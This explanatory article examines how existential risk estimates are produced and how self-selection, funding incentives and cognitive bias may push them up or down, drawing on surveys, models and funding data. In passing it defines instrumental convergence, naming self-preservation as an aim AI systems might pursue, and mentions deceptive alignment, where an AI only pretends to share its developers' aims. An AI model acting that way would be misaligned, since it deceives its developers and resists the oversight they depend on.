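# Who Produces Existential Risk Estimates, and How Selection and Bias Shape the Numbers

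## Existential risk estimates and the objection that believers make them

An existential risk estimate is a probability that humanity will go extinct, or permanently lose most of its potential, within some period, usually a century. It may cover all causes or a single one, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers and donors use these estimates to decide which dangers deserve work and money, and economists have used them to set how heavily to discount the welfare of future people.

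Estimates of existential risk vary widely. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk for the century after 2020 at about one in six. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe from AI.) For AI alone, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, that the chance is effectively zero.

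Most people who publish existential risk estimates chose to study the subject, and critics have long argued that this makes the estimates too high.

### Terms and measures

Extinction means the death of every human being. Existential risk also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A global catastrophe is a disaster short of extinction. The XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, set the threshold at the death of more than 10% of humanity within a short period. A nuclear war and famine that killed two billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

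Nearly all existential risk estimates are credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 10% in extinction by 2100 thinks it is as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Probability can also mean how often an event occurs over many repetitions, as with a smoker's chance of lung cancer.

Different ways of summarising several people's credences can give very different results. Suppose five people put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 2%. The mean is 12.6%, and most of it comes from the person who answered 50%.

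Averaging the log-odds gives a third summary. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes about −2.2 and 0.1% becomes about −6.9. On this scale, going from one in a million to one in a thousand is as large a step as going from 50% to 99.9%, though it is almost invisible on the ordinary percentage scale. The average of the five log-odds is about −3.5, which converts back to 2.9%. The method fails if any answer is exactly zero, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. The same five answers can therefore be summarized as 2%, 2.9% or 12.6%, depending on the method.

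### Why nobody can score the estimates

If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. If it rains on sixty, something is wrong with the forecasts, and anyone can find this out by counting the rainy days, whether or not the forecaster likes rain.

Insurers work from the same kind of record and extend it with computer models. At the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford, Peter Taylor spoke about how these models had made it possible to estimate many extreme risks, and why he expected them to fall short for emerging global threats such as those from biotechnology.

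Humans have never gone extinct, and if they had, nobody would be left to record it. This gap in the data is called the anthropic shadow. Observers can only look back on a history that let them exist, so the absence of past human extinctions is poor evidence that the danger was small.

The risk of disasters that people would survive is easier to estimate, but not by much if they are rare. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) gives the example of an asteroid strike of a size that has a 0.004 probability of happening each year. The chance of seeing none in a century is 0.996^100, or about 67%. An analyst with a hundred years of data would therefore most likely find no strikes, and might well put the risk too low.

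Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Of the sources behind them, 45% relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Every source on AI did so. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) had already complained that none of the published claims of a high extinction risk was based on a rigorous method.

Estimates produced with a model also depend on who makes them. Beard and colleagues report that two groups of scientists applied the same simple model to the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. The difference came from the inputs each group used.

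One established technique for combining expert estimates gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Beard and colleagues doubt that it suits existential risk, because nobody knows how skill at short-range prediction carries over to unprecedented events decades away. Financial incentives do not help much either. Metaculus has a question on human extinction, but it cannot reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so it asks users to answer in good faith.

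Readers can judge an extinction estimate only by the estimator and whatever reasoning the estimator has given, so who the estimator is matters much more here.

### The objection

The strongest form of the objection is that estimates come mostly from people who were already worried, even if all of them are honest and reason well. Estimating the risk of extinction takes effort, and few people make that effort unless they already suspect that the risk is considerable. People who think it negligible work on something else and publish nothing, so their low numbers are missing from any average. Readers who want an expert view then look for people who have spent years on the question, which selects for worried people a second time. No record of failed forecasts ever builds up to correct the result.

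Most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, but it would be misleading to cite them as evidence that most philosophers are. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that surveys of researchers working on long-term AI at OpenAI and DeepMind were misleading in the same way.

Sceptics who are missing from surveys occasionally explain why. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in the early 2010s about future AI, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of the field, refused to take part, so the results leave out his strong opinion. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted online in 2025) quotes his reply that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time."

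Audiences that select themselves for interest are at the other end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their median credence in extinction or severe disempowerment from AI was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. Self-selection may not explain all of this roughly tenfold gap, because the Harvard organisers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys.

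The objection does not apply to every estimate. The Stern Review of 2006, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which compounds to about 9.5% over a century. Nicholas Stern, an economist who did not specialize in human extinction, needed the figure to set a discount rate. But he gave little argument for it, so it adds little independent support for the specialists' estimates.

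### The 2008 Oxford survey and its critics

For years the best-known numbers in the field came from an informal survey at the Oxford conference where Taylor spoke. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, describe how participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. These are the medians:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
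|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
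| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt." They named two errors of judgement: unpacking bias, the tendency to assign more probability to an event after seeing it split into parts, and the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They also mentioned optimism and pessimism.

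Sandberg and Bostrom also cautioned that some of the blanks they left out of the calculation may have meant "zero" and not "no opinion". If five people wrote 1%, 10%, 19%, 30% and 40%, the median would be 19%. If four more left the line blank because they thought the idea absurd, counting them as zeros would lower the median to 1%. Nobody can tell whether anything like this happened in Oxford, because Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people responded. They also did not list self-selection among the possible problems.

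Sandberg was blunter in a blog post a few days after the conference, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), writing that simply having people estimate likelihoods invites cognitive biases, politics and a confusion of probability with concern. He also described a talk by the social scientist Steve Rayner, who linked catastrophist thinking to egalitarian group values and its absence to competitive, market-minded ones. If Rayner was right, a person's sense of doom depends partly on outlook as well as evidence, and any gathering that attracts people with one outlook will skew its average estimate.

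A simple version of this objection appeared around 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum where people discussed AI risk long before it was a respectable subject. One user posted the survey's medians, and another replied that the sample was self-selected for high estimates because it consisted of people who thought these risks important enough to attend a conference about them.

The defence was reasonable too. According to the defender, most attendees were experts on other risks, such as asteroids, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, and had no special attachment to AI. Yet their median estimate for AI was 5%, over a quarter of their 19% median for all causes. The programme of the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference does list varied speakers, from the particle physicist Michelangelo Mangano to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. This answers the suspicion that the 5% came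 from AI enthusiasts. It is a much weaker defence of the 19%, because these specialists may all have come to Oxford because they were inclined to worry about disaster in general.

The defender also suggested that perhaps the people at the conference knew the most and estimates rise as people learn. Field's survey of AI experts fits this explanation, since those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But it fits the critics' explanation equally well, because the same correlation would appear if worry leads people to read about AI safety.

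Michael Aird restated the objection more carefully in 2020, when he published a database of all the quantitative existential risk estimates he could find. He suspected that most of his readers had already seen the 2008 survey's figures, and he believed those figures had contributed to his own change of career. But as the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had pointed out, the survey did not account for response bias, and its respondents had not been trained to give well-calibrated probabilities. Aird also warned that many existential risk estimates were little more than quick guesses, and that it was often hard to tell exactly what people were estimating. He added that the estimators were typically people unusually concerned about existential risk, and so were arguably selected for "above average pessimism."

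In a forum discussion, Aird described how this selection happens even to a careful reader. We listen to people who have shown that they can think seriously about strange futures, but a sensible person who considers such futures unlikely, or impossible to influence, has no reason to demonstrate that ability. Aird had never shown that he could reason about tax policy, because he thought other subjects mattered more, and a tax specialist who ignored him for lacking that record would never hear his reasons. He still considered the published estimates better than nothing, probably by a wide margin. He expected them to be higher than those of an equally able and informed group that nobody had pre-selected, but saw no need for a massive correction.

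### Selection, incentive and cognitive bias

A LessWrong critic of the same period pushed the complaint further. Organisations devoted to preventing doom, he argued, form around the people with the highest estimates. They then raise money in proportion to the danger that donors perceive, and they benefit from a human weakness for stories about the end of the world. (One reply was that, as a scheme for making money, this one was remarkably bad.)

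The critic treated three separate claims as one, as people still do. Selection is about who is in the sample, incentive is about what people are rewarded for saying, and cognitive bias is about the errors people make when they are honestly trying to get the answer right.

Selection, incentives and cognitive bias are easy to confuse because they can all raise a published estimate by the same amount. In an invented case, ten scientists study a newly discovered hazard, and a sound reading of the evidence would lead eight of them to a credence of 1% and two to 11%, for a mean of 3%. If only the two worried scientists publish, the published mean is 11% purely because of selection, since both are sincere and neither has made a mistake. If all ten publish but each adds eight percentage points because a funder likes large numbers, the mean is again 11%, this time because of incentives. If there is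 no funder and all ten publish sincerely, but a recent and vivid accident has raised each one's credence by eight points, the mean is 11% because of cognitive bias.

These cases need different remedies, but someone who sees only the average cannot tell them apart. Finding the eight silent scientists corrects only the first. Anonymous answers might correct the second. Neither step helps in the third, and recruiting another hundred scientists who remember the same accident would only make the wrong answer seem more reliable.

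Each process can also lower the mean. If the two worried scientists leave the field in despair, or nobody invites them to answer, the mean drops to 1%. If an employer dislikes alarm, all ten may lower their answers. Beard and colleagues describe Martin Hellman, who estimated the chance of nuclear war, as openly choosing his evidence to avoid appearing "alarmist". A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* found it plausible that people feel some pressure not to give high probabilities in public, for fear of seeming weird.

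Experts can also honestly underestimate a risk, as David Manheim found when he interviewed infectious disease experts about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. According to Beard and colleagues, these experts tended to reject the idea. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it could not happen, then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. After that, all but one stopped calling it impossible. They would not let him quote them, though, because they thought that discussing such events at all could damage their reputations.

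## How belief decides who joins the field and who stays

If worried people are even moderately more likely than others to join a field, its average risk estimate can be far higher than the population's.

### A model of entry

Suppose everyone in a population has a credence in some catastrophe, and that these credences, converted to log-odds x, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. About two thirds of people then lie within one σ of the mean. Suppose also that a person's chance of joining the field is proportional to exp(kx), where k measures how strongly belief affects the decision and is zero if belief has no effect.

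To get the distribution of x among entrants, multiply the population's bell curve by the chance of joining:

exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²) × exp(kx)

Completing the square turns this into a constant times exp(−(x − μ − kσ²)²/2σ²), which is another bell curve. Entrants have the same spread as everyone else, but their mean is μ + kσ².

Suppose a population has a median credence of 1%, so μ is about −4.6, and σ is 2. About two thirds of people then have credences between 0.14% and 7%. If k is 0.75, someone with a credence of 10% is about six times as likely to join as someone with a credence of 1%. The shift is 0.75 × 4 = 3, which puts the entrants' mean at −1.6 and their median credence at about 17%. This increase comes entirely from who joins, because nobody in the model reasons badly, exaggerates or changes their mind.

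These values are purely illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. With the population's median still at 1%, the entrants' median comes out as follows:

| Spread of opinion in the population | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| σ = 2 | 2.7% | 7% | 17% |
| σ = 3 | 8.7% | 48% | 90% |

Selection can shift the average estimate most where people disagree by orders of magnitude, because its effect grows with the square of σ. If nearly everyone gives a similar probability for a large asteroid strike, even strong self-selection among asteroid specialists will barely change their average. Opinions on AI vary far more widely.

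The model doesn't determine whether the population's 1% or the entrants' 17% is closer to the truth. The entrants may be closer if people with high credences hold them because they have seen better evidence. k can also be negative, since someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to build it. With k at −0.75, the same population would supply a workforce with a median credence of 0.05%.

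A survey of entrants can reveal the population's spread, σ, because entrants have the same spread, but it cannot reveal the strength of selection, k. A field with a median estimate of 17% could come from a population with a median of 1% and strong selection, or from a population with a median of 17% and no selection.

### Leaving the argument and leaving the field

People usually enter the field in stages. They hear a claim, listen to the first argument for it, and go on to the second only if the first seemed good enough. The economist Philip Trammell, using AI safety and Sikhism as examples, has described how the unconvinced drop out at every stage. As a result, most people who know the deeper arguments believe the conclusion, and this would happen whether or not the conclusion were true.

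Suppose an argument has five steps, and 80% of people would accept each one, independently of the others. Only 0.8^5, or 33%, would accept all five, so most people would reject the argument if they heard it to the end. But they would reject different steps. A believer who looks into a sceptic's objection will find that 80% of people accept the disputed step, and will naturally feel secure.

Selection works the same way when people leave. Suppose the chance of staying in the field for another year is proportional to exp(0.05x), so that someone who puts the odds of catastrophe ten times higher than a colleague does is 12% more likely to stay. With σ at 2, each year adds 0.2 to the mean log-odds. If nobody new joins and nobody changes their mind, the median estimate rises from 17% to about 36% in five years.

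Researchers who become less worried about a risk may leave the field, which removes their lower estimates from its average. If ten researchers all put a risk at 20%, and new evidence moves five of them up to 30% and five down to 10%, their average is still 20%. If three of the five at 10% then leave for work that seems more useful, the remaining seven average about 24%. An outsider would see concern in the field rise, even though the evidence did not change the average of the original ten.

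Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, compared the loss of sceptics from a group to a way of cooling a gas. Physicists hold atoms in a trap whose barrier is slightly higher than the atoms' average energy. Occasionally an unusually fast atom escapes, taking more than its share of the energy, and the rest get colder. Yudkowsky argued that when a group suffers a shock, the relatively sceptical members who had been restraining the others leave first. The group can then become more fanatical on average without any member becoming so, although he thought those who stayed might also encourage each other afterwards.

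One of his examples came from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by three psychologists about a flying-saucer group whose predicted flood never arrived. The psychologists reported that most believers kept their beliefs and began seeking converts. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used newly unsealed archives to show that the leader recanted and the group quickly dissolved. He also cites studies of other groups that lost members, conviction or recruits after their prophecies failed. He argues that scholars overestimate how often cults survive such failures because surviving cults are easier to observe than defunct ones.

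That removes much of the historical evidence that groups come back stronger from a shock. A group's average belief still rises when its doubters leave, but this doesn't show how large the effect is among existential risk researchers. Yudkowsky's other examples, such as a split among Ayn Rand's followers and a mailing list that most of its libertarians abandoned, don't show this either.

Worry about AI risk can lead people to leave AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a language model) for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports his claim that AI developers sincerely think their work might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* lists earlier departures, including resignations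 from OpenAI over safety in 2024.

If those who resign are more worried than their colleagues, the average level of worry among the remaining staff falls. But those who resign remain part of the public debate, which a researcher who loses interest might leave. Coxon's post, for example, drew more than 24 million views.

### Surveys of people who have already joined

At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He and the moderator, Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, report the survey results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. Beforehand, their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The medians were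 further apart, at 40–60% for the attendees and 5% for the researchers.

The wording explains some of this gap. Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention." The AI researchers had no such instruction, so those who expected governments to step in could give lower answers. The Harvard survey offered seven ranges, only one of which was below 5%. The middle range was 40–60%, a tempting choice for someone with no firm opinion.

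AI researchers are an imperfect comparison group too. Kestin and Soares point out that career choice may select them for low estimates. The researchers' views have also shifted, and their median estimate in a December 2024 survey was 10%, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

Another of the Harvard questions used the same wording as two earlier polls. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, but other factors may also have contributed, since the polls were taken at different times and the audience included only four undergraduates.

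Invitations can also select people. In February 2026, before that year's Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and none was below 5%.

The organisers acknowledged that the sample was probably skewed towards people who already thought these risks deserved dedicated work. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, given them memos by the central figures behind those ideas, and then polled them. The organisers largely accepted the point about invitations but thought the memos mattered less, because many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Another reader said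 that people who worry about AI's present harms and doubt that human-level AI is near often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

Researchers sort themselves again by employer. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed researchers at several organisations concerned with long-term AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% overall, 70% among respondents from MIRI and 26% among those from OpenAI.

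A survey of 75 researchers from the same period, covering an overlapping set of organisations, found a median of only 10% for existential catastrophe due to AI, even though its question also covered deliberate misuse. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in Bensinger's survey and 1 of 43 in the other. The difference in MIRI's share cannot fully explain the gap, because Bensinger's median was still 26% after excluding MIRI staff and people who gave no affiliation. He noted that the other survey offered a fixed list of answers, with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

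Interviews are even more selective. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and initially published 12. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. DeepMind's Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high," according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

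According to SMARTmania, Palisade concedes that its sample is unrepresentative. Palisade recruited through its own contacts, those who agreed to take part were mainly people with something to say, and safety teams were over-represented. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with AI safety researchers, similarly acknowledges that everyone interviewed was "at least somewhat bought into" the idea of AI as an existential risk. Such interviews are useful for learning why particular insiders worry, but not for estimating what share of insiders do.

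Nanda's reason for staying also complicates the exit model. He said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. Someone who puts the risk at 90% but sees nothing useful to do might therefore quit sooner than someone who puts it at 10% and has a promising project.

### Whether study causes the concern

All of these numbers are also consistent with estimates rising as people learn more, an explanation once offered in defence of the 2008 Oxford survey.

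The most direct support comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Respondents rated how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence," the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. 63% had at most heard of the term. Those who knew it better were less inclined to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated.

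The correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was wider in another comparison, where 15% of people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to keep control of AI systems as they become more capable than humans) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But about 9% of the survey's respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. People who join such a fellowship are likely to know safety vocabulary and to be worried, so their presence alone would produce some correlation between familiarity and concern. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine learning, so a sceptic could use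 the same reasoning to conclude that concern comes from not knowing enough about how AI works.

A survey taken at a single moment cannot settle this, however large it is. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 100 read a book about AI risk. Afterwards, half of the readers are worried, compared with a tenth of everyone else. Two quite different histories could have led there:

| | Selection only | Learning only |
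|---|---|---|
| Worried among the 100 readers, before reading | 50 | 10 |
| Worried among the 100 readers, afterwards | 50 | 50 |
| Worried among the 900 others, afterwards | 90 | 90 |

In the first history, worried people were more likely to read the book, and the book changed nobody's mind. In the second, worry had no effect on who read it, but the book convinced 40 of the 90 readers who had been unworried. A survey taken afterwards would get identical answers in both cases.

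Talking to colleagues could produce the same pattern without any new evidence. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) discusses how deliberating groups tend to become more extreme in the direction their members already leaned. A researcher who joins the field with an estimate of 10% and reaches 30% after two years among worried colleagues may not have moved because of anything they learned about the risk itself.

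Studying the risk does not seem to lead everyone to the same answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review, reports that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about risk. The Summit's answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Study may still raise most people's estimates, but something else must account for much of the difference between them.

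### Beliefs before and after

To separate selection from learning, a study has to survey people before they enter the field. Suppose a university asked every new computer science student how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, then asked again ten years later. The initial gap between future safety researchers and their classmates would measure selection. The researchers' later change, minus any change among classmates exposed to the same news, would estimate the field's effect on their beliefs. The study would also have to keep following people who left the field.

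The Harvard event was a very small version of this, lasting an hour instead of ten years and with no comparison group. It included a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Afterwards, 29 of the 89 people gave a higher answer than before, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. The median rose to the 60–80% range and the mean to 56.9%.

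Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to establish a trend.

Before the event, attendees' familiarity with the subject did not correlate significantly with their estimates. This is weak evidence against the theory that study causes concern, because someone who knew nothing about AI risk and wasn't worried about it had little reason to attend a talk with that title. The unfamiliar people who came were probably more worried than unfamiliar people in general.

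The increase is decent evidence that an hour of argument can change what newcomers say, at least that evening. It is weaker evidence that they learned something true, since the main speaker was a committed advocate and co-wrote the study. People may have felt some pressure to give higher answers, even anonymously. Of the 129 people who answered beforehand, 40 did not answer afterwards. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, their departure raised the measured effect here too.

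Field ran a small randomized experiment in which respondents read either one of three short warnings about technology or a neutral news article about AI. They rated their agreement with the same statements before and after reading. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading for under five minutes is also a poor test of how years of study affect someone's views.

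Individual careers provide longer-term evidence, but each covers only one person. Geoffrey Hinton had spent decades developing neural networks before he left Google in 2023 and began warning about them, so fear of AI is very unlikely to have drawn him into the field. James Lovelock, the British scientist, wrote in 2006 that climate change would kill billions of people this century, and in 2012 he said he had been alarmist. Lovelock was famous enough for newspapers to report his change of mind. A junior researcher who reaches a similar conclusion may take another job, and anyone surveying the field the following year would not know to ask them.

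## Funding, career and media rewards for high estimates

People who study existential risk full time need an income, and most also want the respect of colleagues and some public attention. If these rewards go to people who give high estimates, researchers may raise theirs, perhaps without noticing. An outside observer would see much the same pattern if the rewards went to people who were already worried and no one changed their estimates.

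### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, supplies most of the philanthropic money for work on the dangers of AI. It distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, along with smaller sums from other donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, estimates from Coefficient's published grants that Coefficient gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, in 226 grants. Longview Philanthropy gave about $60 million and Macroscopic about $30 million. The bulletin warns that many of its numbers are best guesses from public information.

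The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in the same year. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown on the Effective Altruism Forum, assigns 86% of that, about $29 million, to AI. Coefficient's share of the four totals is therefore about 77%. This figure is rough because the same money can appear in two rows, and the sum omits governments and the AI companies' own safety teams.

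By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risks, according to Cremer and Kemp's count from its grant database in *Democratising Risk* (2021). If the 2025 estimate is right, Coefficient now gives about twice as much to AI safety in one year as it gave in all the years before 2022.

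A long list of donors can also hide connections between them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by an AI safety research group, names five principal supporters, including Coefficient and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy helped to establish with $55 million. The imbalance among donors is clearer at Epoch AI, which publishes much of the data that AI forecasters use. Its *Support us* page lists nine grants from Coefficient since June 2022, worth about $48 million. The latest, for $22.7 million, was about fifty times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Epoch in the same month.

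Coefficient's own funding sources have become somewhat more varied. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. Donors other than Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) provided more than $200 million of this, over twice as much as the year before.

Most people paid from these grants never publish a probability of catastrophe, and it is impossible to tell from the grant totals whether money changed the estimates of those who do.

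### Cremer and Kemp's critique

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized the field while working in it. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, had co-founded.

Cremer and Kemp argued that the field's most influential work depends on a "techno-utopian approach" that few people share. This approach combines the hope that technology will take humans beyond their present nature, the moral theory that we should maximise total well-being, and the view that effects on the distant future usually matter most. Key funders seem to like these ideas. Cremer and Kemp also described researchers as too similar in class, ideology, nationality and professional background, and said that analytic moral philosophers dominate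 the field's highest levels.

Rewards for high estimates could affect the numbers by influencing which definition of existential risk people use. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who introduced the modern concept of existential risk, counted a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity lived on in peace for a billion years. Suppose two people agree that extinction has a probability of 3% and permanent stagnation a probability of 5%. If one uses Bostrom's definition and the other counts only extinction, they will report existential risks of 8% and 3% respectively.

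Cremer and Kemp argued that where evidence is thin, a risk estimate will partly reflect the researcher's own preferences and imagination. Researchers who are similar to one another are more likely than a varied group to err in the same direction.

But their paper is mainly about values and methods, and it does not compare the estimates of researchers who depend on these donors with those of researchers who don't. Their reforms would not necessarily lower the numbers either. They wanted the field to take more account of how climate change and other disasters can set off further failures, which could well raise some estimates.

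Much of the field's money and many of its researchers come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Cremer (2023) writes in *How effective altruists ignored risk* that some effective altruists urged her and Kemp not to publish their paper, fearing it could cost academic institutions vital donations. She says the two spent months defending their claims, including their use of the word "elitist", and that about a dozen people thanked her privately. One admitted keeping quiet for fear of being "canceled". Another wrote that, after they had raised problems, "someone decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded."

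The private messages sent to Cremer are first-hand evidence that people were afraid to criticise leaders and funders, and that fear can keep them quiet even if they are wrong about the danger. But Cremer selected the messages, and anyone who felt free to criticise had little reason to send her one. People in the movement left 253 comments on the paper, and the movement ran a competition for critiques of itself, though Cremer says that it changed nothing important. Someone who says that the risk is 1% might face the same hostility as someone who criticises leaders or funders, but the messages don't establish that.

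### Choosing believers and changing minds

Kemp told MIT Technology Review (*Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more*, 2022) that a few important funders select, knowingly or not, for ideas they already like. He added, "You have to speak that language to move higher up the hierarchy". Funders can select people who already agree with them without changing anyone's opinion, but having to speak the language to advance also gives people an incentive to learn it.

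Bostrom's own career looks like a case of selection, in which a donor funded someone who already gave a high estimate. Bostrom put existential risk above 25% in a 2002 paper, three years before the Future of Humanity Institute was founded with a donation from the author and entrepreneur James Martin. *The misfit prodigy*, a book chapter about Bostrom, recounts that he heard Martin was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford and made his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, he won Martin over at a dinner.

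Selection by funders adds to selection at entry. In the earlier model of entry, with σ at 2, a k of 0.5 raised the median credence from 1% to 7%. Suppose a funder then mildly prefers higher estimates, with a k of 0.25, which makes it about 1.8 times as likely to support someone who puts the odds of catastrophe ten times higher. The two values of k add up, and the median among funded researchers rises to 17%. With many funders, some might prefer sceptics and partly offset this effect, but when one funder provides three quarters of the money, its preference largely determines the result.

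Funders can also reward disagreement. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, created by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for critical perspectives on AI. His exchange collapsed before the deadline, but Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023. It awarded a prize to an essay arguing that deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' aims, is less than 1% likely by default. The award is evidence against the view that the largest funder funds only alarming conclusions, although one prize is not enough to support a sceptic's career.

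Critics have made the same charge against the people who run surveys. Katja Grace has led all four rounds of the ESPAI, the large survey of AI researchers, and answers the charge in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money she raises also goes to respondents, to encourage more of them to reply and so reduce non-response bias. She says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

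Grace's second point is better than her first. Money may be easy to find because funders like the topic or the results, and a researcher who has never had to worry about funding might still worry if the next survey produced an estimate of 0.01%. But anyone can check how Grace spends the money. The 2023 respondents got the same payment whatever they answered, and most of them had no reason to care what her donors thought. A biased organiser could still influence the result through the choice and wording of questions, though ESPAI includes several versions of the extinction question, which limits this influence.

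### Careers and standing

A high risk estimate makes a researcher's own work seem more important. Suppose someone's life's work will remove one thousandth of the risk from engineered pandemics. If the risk is 10%, that person has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, compared with one in a million if the risk is 0.1%. After twenty years in a laboratory, a researcher could prefer the higher estimate without being greedy.

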